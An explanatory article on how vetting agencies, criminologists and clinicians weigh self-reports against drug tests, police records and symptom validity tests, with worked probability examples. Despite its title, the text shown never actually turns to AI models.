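# How human institutions weigh self-reports in vetting, clinical assessment and lie detection, and what carries over to AI models

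## Self-reports and what it means for them to add evidence

A self-report is what a person says about their own past conduct, present state, intentions or dispositions. Many institutions depend on self-reports. Applicants for a security clearance fill in forms about drug use, debts and foreign contacts, pilots declare their illnesses to a medical examiner, and psychiatrists ask patients about suicidal thoughts. These institutions usually have other evidence too, such as police files, laboratory tests, financial data or activity logs. Here, "record" means all evidence that does not depend on the subject's word.

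It is hard to decide how much a person's answer should count alongside the record, because the person often has a reason to distort it. Psychologists use the term "response distortion" for answering in a way that makes one look better or worse than one is, whether deliberately or not. Much of the problem is arithmetic that is short enough to do in full.

### What people report on

Self-reports have four kinds of object, and they differ in how and when anyone can check them.

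| Object | Typical question | What can check the answer | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past act | Have you used cocaine in the last seven years? | Police files, laboratory tests, bank data, witnesses | At once, if the act left a trace |
| Present state | Are you in pain? | Physical signs, behavior, specialized tests | Now, but only in part |
| Intention | Will you keep taking your medication? | What the person then does | Later |
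| Lasting disposition | Do you lose your temper easily? | Conduct on many occasions | Over months or years |

Reports of past acts are the easiest to check, though the absence of a record proves little because much drug use and offending is never recorded. People can observe their own present states, such as pain, better than anyone else can, and are often the only ones who can observe them at all. An examiner can look for signs that fit or conflict with a report of pain, but cannot observe the pain itself.

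Intentions raise a different problem, since an answer can turn out wrong without having been a lie. A patient may sincerely promise to stay on his medication and stop a month later. Dispositions are even harder to judge, because no single outburst settles whether someone has a bad temper, and people can be honestly mistaken about their own character. Many ordinary questions also mix these objects. "Do you have a drinking problem?" covers past acts, a present state and a general tendency, so a "no" may be a lie about last weekend and an honest opinion about the rest.

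### The weight of an admission and of a denial

To evaluate a set of answers, someone has to compare them with a criterion, the fact or outcome that counts as the right answer. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for a post and 50 of them hide a disqualifying fact. An interviewer asks all 1,000 about it directly. Of the 50, 40% admit it. Of the other 950, 1% wrongly seem to admit it, perhaps because they misunderstood the question or the interviewer misheard the reply.

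The base rate, or how common the condition is in the group, is 5%. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test flags, is 40%. Specificity, the share of non-cases that it clears, is 99%. In a group of 1,000 people, the interviewer gets 20 real admissions and, on average, 9.5 mistaken ones. The positive predictive value, the share of people who admit to the condition and really have it, is therefore 20 out of 29.5, or about 68%.

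Thirty people deny falsely and 940.5 deny truthfully, so the chance that a denier is hiding the fact is 30 out of 970.5, or about 3.1%. An admission raises the probability from 5% to 68%, while a denial lowers it only to 3.1%.

The likelihood ratio expresses the same thing without the base rate. It is how much more probable an answer is if the suspected fact is true than if it is false. For the admission it is 0.40 / 0.01 = 40, and for the denial 0.60 / 0.99 = 0.61. A ratio of 1 would mean that the answer carries no information. To use the ratio, one multiplies it by the odds before the question:

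odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

Odds of 50 to 950 are about 0.053. Multiplying them by 40 gives odds of 2.1, or a probability of 68%. Multiplying the original odds by 0.61 instead gives 0.032, or a probability of 3.1%.

A denial is weak evidence here because almost everyone with nothing to hide denies, and so do most people who are hiding something. Getting more of the people who are hiding something to admit it would also make the remaining denials stronger evidence. If the institution could get 80% of the 50 to admit it, a denial would lower the probability that someone is hiding something to about 1%.

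The example assumes that few people admit to the condition falsely, because admitting it hurts them. That assumption fails where an admission brings money or relief from duty, as in some injury claims. If 20% of people without the condition claimed it instead of 1%, with everything else unchanged, the same admission would raise the probability from 5% to only 9.5%.

The positive predictive value also falls when the hidden fact is rarer. If only 5 of the 1,000 people hide it, the interviewer gets 2 real admissions and about 10 mistaken ones. The positive predictive value drops to 17%, even though the question is as good as before and the likelihood ratio is still 40. Spying and suicide are both far rarer than the 5% in the original example, which makes them hard to predict by any method.

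### When the answer adds to the record

So far we have assumed that the interviewer has only the person's answer. In practice, the interviewer usually also has a file, so the answer is useful to the extent that it adds to what the file shows. Predictive validity is how strongly a measure relates to a later outcome. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Incremental validity is how much prediction improves when a new source is added to those already in use.

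*The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) traces the idea of incremental validity to the psychologist Sechrest, who in 1963 asked that any test meant for practical use improve on information that was already cheap and routine. At a minimum, he thought, it should beat a brief case history, simple biographical data and a short interview. Sechrest thus treated what people say in interviews as part of the baseline. In vetting, the baseline is often the record, and the self-report has to add to it.

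With two sources the calculation is simple. Revelle's textbook chapter *Multiple correlation and multiple regression* derives the best weight for each predictor and shows that the weights, each multiplied by its predictor's correlation with the outcome, add up to R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the two predictors explain together. Putting those steps together gives:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 r₁ r₂ r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

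Here r₁ is the correlation between the record and the outcome, r₂ is the correlation between the self-report and the outcome, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the record and the self-report. If the record correlates .40 with later misconduct, the self-report correlates .30, and the two correlate .50 with each other, then R² is (.16 + .09 − .12) / .75 = .173, and R, the combined correlation, is about .416. Adding the self-report raises the correlation from .40 to .416, which is hardly worth the cost of an interview. If the record and the self-report were uncorrelated, the combined correlation would be .50.

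The self-report alone predicts the outcome equally well in both cases, which differ only in how much it overlaps with the record. With an overlap of .50, a self-report that correlated only .20 with misconduct would add nothing, because its resemblance to the record would already produce that correlation (.40 × .50 = .20). A self-report helps when the person knows something that the record lacks and is willing to say it. An agency learns a lot from an applicant who mentions a theft that nobody reported, but very little from one who honestly lists three convictions already in the police computer.

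Revelle's chapter also describes a case in which an answer improves a prediction even though it doesn't predict the outcome by itself. Would-be stockbrokers rated their own need for achievement, which correlated .30 with success, and their own anxiety, which did not correlate with success. Using both ratings raised the correlation to .35. The chapter suggests that some applicants exaggerate their need for achievement and hide their anxiety, whereas those who report anxiety are probably telling the truth, so the anxiety score helps correct the achievement score for faking. The chapter enlarges the correlations to make the effect visible, but says the pattern came from a real high-stakes employment test.

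Hunsley and Meyer found no agreed standard for how large an increment is worth having in clinical work. For comparison, they cite personnel research in which tests of general mental ability correlated .51 with job performance, and adding a sample of the actual work raised the figure to .63. They suggest that a measure entered third into a prediction does reasonably well if its separate contribution (the semipartial correlation, which excludes what it shares with the earlier measures) is between .15 and .20. The self-report in the example above contributes about .115, even though it is entered second.

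Studies can also make self-reports look better than they are. Hunsley and Meyer describe a hypothetical comparison of ratings by teachers, parents and adolescents as predictors of a psychiatric diagnosis. If the diagnosis comes from interviewing the adolescents, their own ratings will do well partly because the same people supplied both the prediction and the criterion. Any study that checks one self-report against another has this problem, and a bias shared by the two will look like accuracy. A serious test of self-reports needs a criterion from a different source. Even if self-reports improve prediction in such a test, they may not help as much in practice, because a regression equation combines its sources consistently and, as Hunsley and Meyer point out, people do so less well.

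### What interviewers can tell by watching

There is little good evidence that even a good interviewer can see who is lying, though an institution without a record might hope so. American courts have relied on something close to this ability, with model instructions that tell jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand".

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. A typical statement lasted 52 seconds, and the judges had no training from the experimenters, no polygraph and no chance to look anything up. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They correctly recognized 61.34% of the truthful statements but only 47.55% of the lies, because they tended to believe people.

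At these rates, an interviewer assessing the roughly 970 denials from the earlier example would correctly identify about 14 of the 30 false deniers, but would also judge about 364 truthful people to be lying. Fewer than 4% of the people judged to be lying would actually be lying, compared with 3.1% of all the deniers. In the studies, a verdict of "lie" was right 55.84% of the time, but that figure comes from experiments in which half of the statements were lies.

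Experience does not seem to make people better at detecting lies. In 20 comparisons where experts such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists assessed the same statements as ordinary people, Bond and DePaulo found no advantage for the experts. There is also little sign that a few people are unusually good at it. In later work by the same two researchers, which Science News described in *Lie defectives*, the best individual scores were about 75%, no higher than guessing would have produced among so many participants.

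One explanation is that people watch for the wrong things. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact, and *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) lists such false stereotypes among the explanations earlier researchers had proposed. Comparisons between media fit this explanation. Bond and DePaulo found that judges did worse with silent video than with a written transcript, and that video with sound gave no significant advantage over the transcript. They also found that people with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest on video, apparently whether or not they were lying. This is a problem for vetting, where an honest applicant may have a career at stake.

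These results generalize only so far. Most of the judges were students, and the experiments deliberately removed things that matter outside the laboratory, such as knowledge of the speaker's motives and time to investigate. Bond and DePaulo accept this, but reject the complaint that researchers have studied only trivial lies. They also cite a survey in which people described how they had discovered a lie. Discovery had usually taken days, weeks or months, and had involved physical evidence or a third party. So the laboratory results are a reason to distrust the interviewer's impression, but they don't show how well an interview works when someone follows up on the answers.

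### Four questions for each institution

Institutions differ a great deal in what surrounds their questions, and four things about those surroundings largely settle how much an answer is worth.

Checking answers catches some lies, and the prospect of a check may discourage others. Checks also give the institution a criterion to compare answers against, and without one it cannot learn whether its questions work.

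People have more reason to answer truthfully when a lie could lead to dismissal or prosecution than when it would have no consequences. The penalty matters only to the extent that they expect someone to find out.

How much an institution can learn from a denial depends on what happens to people who tell the truth. If an honest answer ends a career, the people with the most to report have the most reason to keep quiet, and the 40% who admitted the fact in the example may shrink to almost nobody. The institution then learns almost nothing from a denial. Harsher penalties for lying will not necessarily fix this, because a person may still prefer a small risk of being caught to the certain loss that follows an honest answer.

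An answer about loyalty, mood or plans can become outdated if the person later divorces, runs into debt or falls ill. An answer about last year's drug use doesn't have this problem, because it describes something that has already happened. An institution that relies on the first kind of answer for five years is assuming that such changes won't matter much.

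## Self-reported drug use and offending checked against tests and records

The worked example in the previous section assumed that 40% of people with something to hide would admit it. Researchers can measure the real share for illegal drugs, because drugs leave traces in the body that a laboratory can test for. No such test exists for theft or assault, so criminologists compare people's answers with police and court records.

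### What a drug test can detect

A drug test is a fair check on an answer only if it covers the same period as the question. Urine usually shows drug use for two to four days, according to Harrison and Hughes in *Introduction—The Validity of Self-Reported Drug Use*, the opening of a 1990s monograph from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse. Saliva usually shows it for only 12 to 24 hours. In *Concordance Between Substance Use Self-Report and Hair Analysis in Community-Based Adolescents*, Wade, Sullivan and colleagues (2023) tested 3.9 cm hair samples, which cover about three months but miss roughly the last week, because drug-bearing hair takes 7 to 10 days to reach the surface of the scalp.

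A positive drug test can be misleading. Harrison and Hughes describe a study of 37 methadone patients who gave urine samples three times a week. The patients reported cocaine use on 20% of occasions and tested positive on 68%, but part of that gap was carryover from earlier use, because a large dose several days before a test can leave as much in the urine as a small recent one. Drugs can also get into hair from outside the body, and some bind more strongly to dark hair than to fair hair.

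Cheap screening tests also introduce errors. Wade and colleagues analyzed 1,390 hair samples, and 225 screened positive. Excluding positives due to prescribed medicines left 163, and washing the hair and retesting it with a more exact method left 145. These steps eliminated more than a third of the initial positives, although a few of those may have been real, since some samples had too little hair for the second test.

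Tests also miss a lot of drug use. In *Recreational Drug Use at a Music Festival*, 141 people said they used cocaine, but hair tests found it in only 53 of them. Tests found cannabis in 47 of the 224 people who reported using it. Few people would invent drug use for a researcher, so in most of these cases the tests probably missed real use.

### How often people deny a drug that the test finds

The best-known comparisons come from American jails. Staff in the Drug Use Forecasting program, later renamed Arrestee Drug Abuse Monitoring (ADAM), asked people who had just come into custody to do a voluntary interview and give a voluntary urine sample. *The Self-Report Method for Measuring Delinquency and Crime* (Thornberry and Krohn, 2000) reports that about 90% agreed to the interview and 80% gave a sample.

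Among men arrested in New York in 1988, 47% said they had used cocaine and 74% tested positive. These totals don't identify who lied, but they show that at least 36% of the positive tests (27 of every 74) came from men who had not reported cocaine, even if every man who reported it also tested positive. The minimum for marijuana was only 7%, since 28% reported it and 30% tested positive. In Houston, however, 15% reported marijuana and 43% tested positive, so at least 65% of the positives there were unreported.

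Whether people admit to drug use also seems to depend on what they stand to gain or lose by it. In *The Validity of Self-Reports of Drug Use at Treatment Admission*, Wish, Hoffman and Nemes studied clients of a treatment program in Washington, DC. According to Harrison and Hughes, 96% of those who tested positive for heroin on entry had reported using it, and 82% of those who tested positive for cocaine had reported using cocaine. After treatment, hair tests found opiates in 62% of a smaller group, of whom only 36% reported using them. Wish and colleagues suggest that clients may have wanted to show that the treatment had helped. The comparison is rough, because few clients took part in the follow-up and hair tests have the faults described above.

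The table below adds other groups. *Recreational Drug Use at a Music Festival* covers festivalgoers, and *A follow-up study of heroin addicts (VEdeTTE2)* covers people addicted to heroin. *Validity of self-reported substance use* covers a youth cohort in Rafsanjan, Iran, and *Feasibility of using breath sampling of non-volatiles* covers people on a night out. "At least" marks a minimum calculated from totals, as for New York.

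| Group | Positive tests that the person had denied | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People entering drug treatment | Heroin 4%, cocaine 18% | Harrison and Hughes |
| Festival-goers | MDMA 8%, cocaine 13%, ketamine 18% | *Recreational Drug Use at a Music Festival* |
| Heroin users at follow-up | Heroin 22%, cocaine 57% | *A follow-up study of heroin addicts (VEdeTTE2)* |
| Arrested men, New York, 1988 | Marijuana at least 7%, cocaine at least 36% | Thornberry and Krohn |
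| Young adults involved in crime | Cocaine at least 66% | Harrison and Hughes |
| People on a night out | Cocaine at least 74% | *Feasibility of using breath sampling of non-volatiles* |
| Youth cohort, Rafsanjan | Opium 61%, methadone 80%, cannabis 90% | *Validity of self-reported substance use* |

The studies used different tests and asked about different periods, and some were tiny (the 57% is 12 people out of 21), so small differences in the table mean little. The large differences affect how strongly a denial indicates non-use. If nearly all non-users truthfully deny use, a denial of heroin use on entering treatment has a likelihood ratio of about 0.04, which makes it strong evidence of non-use, while a denial of cannabis use in Rafsanjan has a ratio of about 0.9 and is almost no evidence.

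### Matching totals can hide mismatched people

Survey totals sometimes look accurate only because two kinds of error cancel out. Harrison and Hughes describe a random sample of 1,200 workers at an American steel plant, where 9.4% reported recent drug use and 7.8% had a positive urine test. Only about half of those who tested positive, on urine or hair, had reported recent use. The reported total was still higher than the urine-test total because other workers reported drug use that the tests did not find.

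Wade and colleagues found an extreme mismatch between self-reports and hair tests among children aged 9 to 13 in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, a long-running American project. They chose 93% of the cases because the children seemed at high risk of using drugs. The child reported more than a sip or a puff in 136 cases, and the hair tested positive in 145, but only 23 cases were in both groups, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

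The answer and the test still agreed in 83% of cases, because most children denied using anything and tested negative. Kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement was about 82%, so kappa was (0.831 − 0.818) / (1 − 0.818), or 0.07. For comparison, *Accuracy of Self-Reported Drug Use Among Offenders* reports a kappa of 0.52 for any drug use in the past 72 hours among people in ten American jails between 2007 and 2010.

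In the ABCD sample, 122 of the 145 positive cases, or 84%, came with no report of drug use. These were not necessarily all lies, because the interviewers asked only about drugs the child had heard of, and a child may not know what was in a vape. The 113 reports without a positive test may also be honest, since the questions mostly covered a year and the hair tests about three months. *When substance use is underreported* found a similar pattern among 1,002 young adults with an average age of about 20, whose self-reports fell 30% to 60% below hair tests for most substances.

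The largest review, *Agreement between self-reported illicit drug use and biological samples* (Bharat, Webb and colleagues, 2023), is more favorable to self-report. It pooled 207 studies and found good to excellent overall agreement. Few people who denied drug use tested positive, but this can happen even when most users lie, if users are rare. In the ABCD sample, only about 10% of those who denied use tested positive, yet most of those who tested positive had denied use. Such errors are tolerable when an institution wants to estimate how common drug use is, but not when it wants to identify the users among its applicants. Bharat and colleagues also found that the share of users who admitted their use varied with the drug, the sample and the setting.

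### Offending in answers and in police files

Criminologists began using self-reports because they distrusted official records. In the 1940s Austin Porterfield asked 337 college students whether they had committed any of 55 offenses that had brought juveniles before courts in the Fort Worth area of Texas. According to Thornberry and Krohn, all of the students had committed at least one, but few had ever come into contact with the law. A study from the same decade found that under 1.5% of the violations in caseworkers' notes had led to an official complaint.

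Some of the extra offenses in self-reports are trivial. Young people have listed hiding a classmate's books as theft and roughhousing with a brother as serious assault. Later surveys therefore ask what happened, what the goods were worth and whether anyone got hurt. But most of the gap between self-reports and police records exists because an offense enters a police file only if somebody notices it, reports it and writes it down.

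Yet people also leave out offenses that the police know about. In the National Youth Survey, which followed 1,725 young Americans, David Huizinga and Delbert Elliott compared arrests with respondents' answers in two ways. When they required a close match, respondents had not reported 32% of the offenses behind their arrests. When they accepted any reported offense that could conceivably have led to the arrest, the figure fell to 22%. The figures differ largely because respondents and police may label the same incident differently. For example, a boy may report a gang fight that the police recorded as disturbing the peace. The 22% includes lies, lapses of memory, and presumably some arrests of people who had not committed the offense.

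Other studies found more complete reporting. Respondents reported 83% of the offenses they had been arrested for in a southern Californian school sample and 95% in a Honolulu one. In the Californian study, they were more likely to leave out serious offenses than minor ones, which makes self-reports less useful for finding serious offenders.

In a Seattle study by Michael Hindelang, Travis Hirschi and Joseph Weis, self-reported police contact correlated .70 to .83 with official records, while self-reported offending correlated about .60. People seem readier to admit an arrest than the act behind it, though the correlation for offending should be lower anyway because most offenses never enter official records.

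### Whether the record is the truth

An official file can omit offenses that a person committed, as the Texas students and the caseworkers' notes show, so a mismatch between the file and a self-report is not always the person's error. Files are useful evidence because officials usually write them near the time of the event, and their contents do not depend on how the subject wants to look. But treating a file as the truth assumes that it is complete and that officials record everyone's offenses alike.

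Officials also don't record everyone in the same way. The criminologist Thorsten Sellin pointed out in 1931 that crime figures lose value with each procedural step between the offense and the count. A 1936 study found that the estimated number of delinquents doubled when it included children whom adults had sent to unofficial agencies instead of the children's court. It also found that race and religion seemed to affect where a child was sent.

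Some mismatches between self-reports and police records are hard to interpret because either source may be wrong. In Seattle, the correlation between self-reported offending and police records was .58 to .65 for white boys and for girls of both races, but only .35 for Black boys. Black boys may have reported their offending less honestly, or the police may have recorded it less accurately, and Thornberry and Krohn say it is hard to tell which happened. A later study in Pittsburgh found no consistent difference by race.

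Records also lag behind behavior. The Pittsburgh researchers compared boys' answers with court petitions filed before and after the first interview. Boys who reported the most serious offending had about three times the odds of a petition, and the relation held in both periods. Some boys had therefore told an interviewer about serious offending before a court had a record of it.

The file is still worth having, because people leave out some of the offenses that led to their arrests.

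### When people report accurately

People admit more drug use when they can answer privately, especially when they do not have to say the answer aloud. Roger Tourangeau and Tom Smith asked adults about drug use in three ways (Thornberry and Krohn also report the comparison). When an interviewer read out the questions and typed in the answers, 44.8% said they had ever used drugs. This rose to 58% when respondents typed their own answers, and to 66.3% when they also heard the questions through earphones. The researchers did not check these answers against drug tests, so they assumed that more admissions meant more truthful answers. Anonymity alone may have less effect. The Seattle researchers randomly assigned people to give their names or remain anonymous, and found no consistent difference.

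A coin can protect people more thoroughly. In the randomized response method, each person tosses a coin out of the interviewer's sight, says "yes" if it lands on heads, and answers truthfully if it lands on tails. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the group's rate is easy to recover:

share who did it = 2 × (share who said "yes") − 1

In a randomized-response survey, a private coin flip can tell half the respondents to say "yes" whatever the truth, so if 70% say "yes", about 40% did it. When Paul Tracy and James Fox used randomized response to ask people in Philadelphia about arrests already on file, it cut error by about 74% among those with several arrests but increased it among those with only one. A test in Seattle found no benefit. The method is useless for vetting because it can't show whether a particular person did it.

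Bharat and colleagues found that self-reports were generally reliable in clinical trials and where an admission carried no penalty. Self-reports also agreed better with test results when researchers told participants that a test would follow. The odds ratio was 2.9, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 6.9.

Stigma differs by drug and by place. *The validity of self-reported drug use with urine test* found that few users in an Azari population in northwestern Iran admitted their drug use, whereas an earlier study among Turkmen in the north, who use opium as a traditional medicine, had found that 93% did. The paper attributes part of the difference to stigma. Stigma may also have affected the answers of the young adults involved in crime in the table above. Three-quarters admitted having dealt drugs, but far fewer admitted using cocaine than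 tested positive for it. The researchers thought using crack had become more shameful than selling it. Harrison and Hughes warn that contaminated hair could also explain the result, which seems plausible for people who handle the drug.

People are more willing to report drug use from long ago than from last week. In *The Use of Self-Report and Drugs Tests*, Pudney and MacDonald used this difference to study people arrested in England and Wales. They found that an admitted history of drug use helps identify people who may be hiding current use, so researchers can reserve drug tests for them. But an American study that followed high school seniors to age 32 found that some later denied drug use they had once reported. This was uncommon for illegal drugs, but more common among people who had gone into the military, the police or firefighting.

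The design of the questions and how people interpret them can also change the answers. Fewer people reported drug use on a questionnaire that let them skip the remaining questions after a "no". In one study that Harrison and Hughes describe, nearly 20% of those who reported dealing drugs in weekly interviews had not mentioned it in an interview about their whole lives. Many seem to have sold small amounts occasionally and may not have thought of that as dealing.

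## Tests for exaggerated or concealed symptoms

Assessors can check some answers against outside evidence, such as laboratory tests and police files. Pain, low mood and poor memory often leave no such evidence, so psychologists look for signs of distortion in the answers themselves. People who invent or hide symptoms have to guess how a real patient or a healthy person would answer, and many guess wrong in predictable ways.

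### Kinds of distortion and kinds of test

People feign when they invent a symptom, and exaggerate when they overstate a real one. Malingering means doing either on purpose for an outside reward, such as compensation or release from military duty. People minimize when they play symptoms down, for example to pass a fitness-for-duty examination. Some answer carelessly, without reading the questions. Others are sincerely wrong, like the many anxious people who complain of a failing memory but score normally on memory tests.

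*American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* (Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of test. A symptom validity test checks whether a person's complaints are believable. A performance validity test checks whether scores on tasks such as memory tests reflect the person's real ability. Psychologists used to call the second kind "effort tests", but the statement advises against the name because scoring badly on purpose can take a lot of effort.

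The two kinds of test don't always agree, since someone may exaggerate memory problems while hiding depression. Patients' complaints also predict their performance poorly. In *Relationship between subjective cognitive concerns and objective neurocognitive performance* (2025), patients who reported many cognitive problems did not score significantly worse on cognitive tests than those who reported few, but they failed performance validity tests more often.

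### Scales inside a questionnaire

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a long true-false questionnaire about personality and mental illness. Its validity scales are embedded, meaning they use answers to the same questionnaire that measures the symptoms. *Clinical Consultation in the Workplace* describes the validity scales in a recent version, the MMPI-2-RF.

One scale counts answers that are rare in the general population. Seriously ill people also give many of these answers, so a second scale counts answers that are rare even among psychiatric patients. Someone who scores high on the second scale is reporting a collection of symptoms that few real patients have. Other scales do the same for physical symptoms and memory complaints.

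Two more scales are meant to detect concealment. One counts how often a person denies common faults, such as ever having been angry, and the other counts how often they claim to be unusually well adjusted. People who really are scrupulous or contented can also score high. Researchers have studied concealment less than exaggeration. When Picard, Aparcero and colleagues pooled 27 studies of how well the MMPI scales detect concealment, the previous such analysis of the MMPI-2 was more than two decades old. Employers face a similar problem with faking on hiring questionnaires.

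Inconsistency scales compare answers to pairs of related items. Someone who answers "true" to both "I sleep well" and "I lie awake most nights" may be agreeing with everything or not reading. But illness can also cause such answers. In *Differentiating Functional Cognitive Disorder from Early Neurodegeneration*, four patients with mild cognitive impairment and two with functional cognitive disorder failed or nearly failed the MMPI's checks for random or fixed answering, while no healthy participant did.

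The Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS) is a separate test of 75 true-false items about odd or improbable symptoms. *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples* quotes one item, "When I can't remember something, hints do not help". The test originally flagged people who reported more than 14 such symptoms, but many translated versions use a cutoff of more than 16 because the lower one flagged too many honest people.

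### A memory test that is hard to fail

The Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM) shows people 50 pictures and then asks them to pick each one from a pair. A person with no memory of the pictures can only guess, and will get about 25 right. The probability of getting 18 or fewer right by guessing is:

P(18 or fewer) = [C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,18)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.032

C(50,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k items right out of 50. Only about 3% of people who remembered nothing would score 18 or lower. People with real memory problems usually remember something, so they are even less likely to score this low. A score of 18 therefore suggests that the person knew many of the right answers and avoided them. *Proposal for a new tool assessing validity performance in forensic neuropsychological testing* (2025) uses the same binomial calculation to set chance-level cutoffs for a new test of abstract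 reasoning.

Most people who feign never score as low as 18 out of 50. That score requires 32 errors, while someone who only wants to look forgetful may stop at 10 or 15, and someone who feigns by guessing will score about 25. Even a person who deliberately chose the wrong picture 60% of the time would score 18 or below only about one time in three.

The ordinary TOMM cutoff is therefore much higher, and anyone who gets fewer than 45 answers right fails. This cutoff works because the task looks difficult but is so easy that most people with real brain injuries pass it. A score of 40 is well above chance, but it is lower than nearly all of these patients score.

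### Accuracy and the case for several tests

Psychologists usually set cutoffs for performance tests so that at least 90% of genuine patients pass, which means many people who are feigning will pass too. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the Test of Memory Malingering* (Martin, Schroeder and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 articles on the test, known as the TOMM. The table shows its results alongside those from two sources on the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS), *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples* and *Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics*.

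| Test and cutoff | People compared | Sensitivity | Specificity | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TOMM, usual cutoff | Pooled studies | 46–56% | 96–98% | Martin and colleagues |
| TOMM, fewer than 49 right | Pooled studies | 59–70% | 91–97% | Martin and colleagues |
| SIMS, more than 16 symptoms | Pooled studies | About 91% | About 65% | *Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples* |
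| SIMS, 14 or more | People told to feign, and controls | 100% | 83% | *Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics* |
| SIMS, 14 or more | Suspected malingerers, and psychiatric patients in prison | 77% | 49% | *Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics* |

The last two rows show how much accuracy a test can lose outside the laboratory. The SIMS detected every volunteer who was faking symptoms, but it also flagged about half of the prisoners whom doctors had diagnosed before they were imprisoned. Even so, of the instruments in that study, which included MMPI-2 scales, only the SIMS was sensitive enough to pick out suspected malingerers.

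Sweet and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of performance tests in general. One found a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 95%, for a likelihood ratio of 11.2, and the other found 69% and 90%, for a ratio of 6.9. If 40% of the people an examiner sees are performing invalidly, a failed test raises the probability that a given person is doing so to 88% with the first ratio and 82% with the second. If only 10% are, the second ratio raises it to 43%, so most failures would come from people performing validly. A pass is weaker evidence, and with the second set of figures it lowers a probability of 40% to about 19%.

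A single failed test is weak evidence that a patient is feigning. In one study that Sweet and colleagues cite, about 40% of credible clinic patients with no motive to feign failed one test. Part of the reason is that each added test gives a genuine patient another chance to fail. If an examiner gives seven independent tests that each wrongly flag 10% of genuine patients, 52% of those patients will fail at least one, but only 15% will fail two or more. According to the consensus statement, such calculations overestimate the errors seen in real patients, and the evidence supports a threshold of two failures when the examiner gives up to seven to nine tests but is too limited to set a rule for larger batteries.

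Requiring failure on two tests also reduces false positives when each test is poor alone. Among people with early Alzheimer's disease, a cutoff on a digit-repetition task wrongly flagged 13% and a cutoff on a word-recognition task flagged 70%, but only 5% failed both. *Indicators of Impulsivity in Routine Clinical Assessment of Adult ADHD* (2025) treats two failures as the accepted rule for performance tests, but finds no generally accepted criterion for invalid self-reports on questionnaires.

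### How common invalid answers are

Estimates of how many people with a legal or financial claim feign symptoms run to about 30%, and Sweet and colleagues assume 40% in their worked example. Some estimates come from surveys of neuropsychologists and others from failure rates on the tests. Those failure rates include honest people who failed and leave out feigners who passed.

The size of that problem is clearest for ordinary patients. Roor, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population*, pooled 47 studies covering 6,484 patients and found that 16% failed. In the four studies that excluded patients who stood to gain from looking ill, 10% did. If the tests have a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 90%, one can solve for the true rate:

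share failing = 0.69 × true rate + 0.10 × (1 − true rate)

If a test fails about 70% of patients who perform invalidly and 10% of those who perform validly, a failure rate of 16% implies that about 10% of patients performed invalidly, and a failure rate of 10% implies that nobody did. These figures are rough because tests differ in specificity, but a 10% failure rate alone is no evidence that anyone was feigning.

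The same arithmetic explains a dispute about the SIMS. *Prevalence of Symptom Overreporting in the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS)* (Puente-López, Pina and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% of 8,844 patients in non-forensic settings scored above 16. If the test's specificity is 65%, about 2% of the patients were overreporting and nearly all the high scores were false alarms. If its specificity is 90%, about 32% were overreporting. *The Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS)* (Van Impelen, Merckelbach and colleagues, 2014) had reported specificities of only 37% to 59% among clinical patients, but Puente-López and colleagues object that the studies behind those figures assumed all the patients were honest. Settling the dispute requires a criterion that doesn't depend on the patients' own answers.

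Researchers also disagree about functional seizures, which look like epilepsy but are not caused by epileptic activity in the brain. Roor and colleagues found that 33% of these patients failed a performance test, compared with 11% of patients with epilepsy. An earlier review by Laura McWhirter and colleagues found no such difference, but Roor and colleagues criticize it for including people with dementia and for not weighting the studies. In *Cognition and metacognition in functional motor symptoms and functional seizures* (2026), 2% to 8% of participants failed, with no significant difference between patients and controls. Those patients had volunteered for a study, whereas the 33% figure came from clinical evaluations, where more may have depended on the result.

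Financial incentives seem to affect how patients report symptoms, although their effect is hard to separate from that of illness. In *Noncredible Complaints and Symptom Validity in Patients With Chronic Pain* (2025), 48% of patients who were receiving benefits or in litigation gave invalid answers on one scale, compared with 24% of the others. The study had only about 70 patients, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for pain severity.

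### Coaching

All these accuracy figures depend on the examinee not knowing what the test is for. A claimant who has read that the TOMM is easy can do well on it and fake errors on the other tests. Examiners therefore withhold instructions and scoring rules from non-psychologists, and AACN's *official position papers and statements* include a separate 2022 position on test security.

Some people recognize the tests without help. In *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, eight of 20 people told to feign named the TOMM as a test for malingering, though 16 of the 20 still failed it. The SIMS may be easier to recognize because all its symptoms are improbable. According to *The detection of malingering in whiplash-related injuries*, Giger and Merten compared it with a newer questionnaire that mixes improbable symptoms with real ones. The newer questionnaire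 detected 90% of healthy people faking whiplash symptoms, and the SIMS detected 80%. But these volunteers had less at stake than claimants and less reason to prepare.

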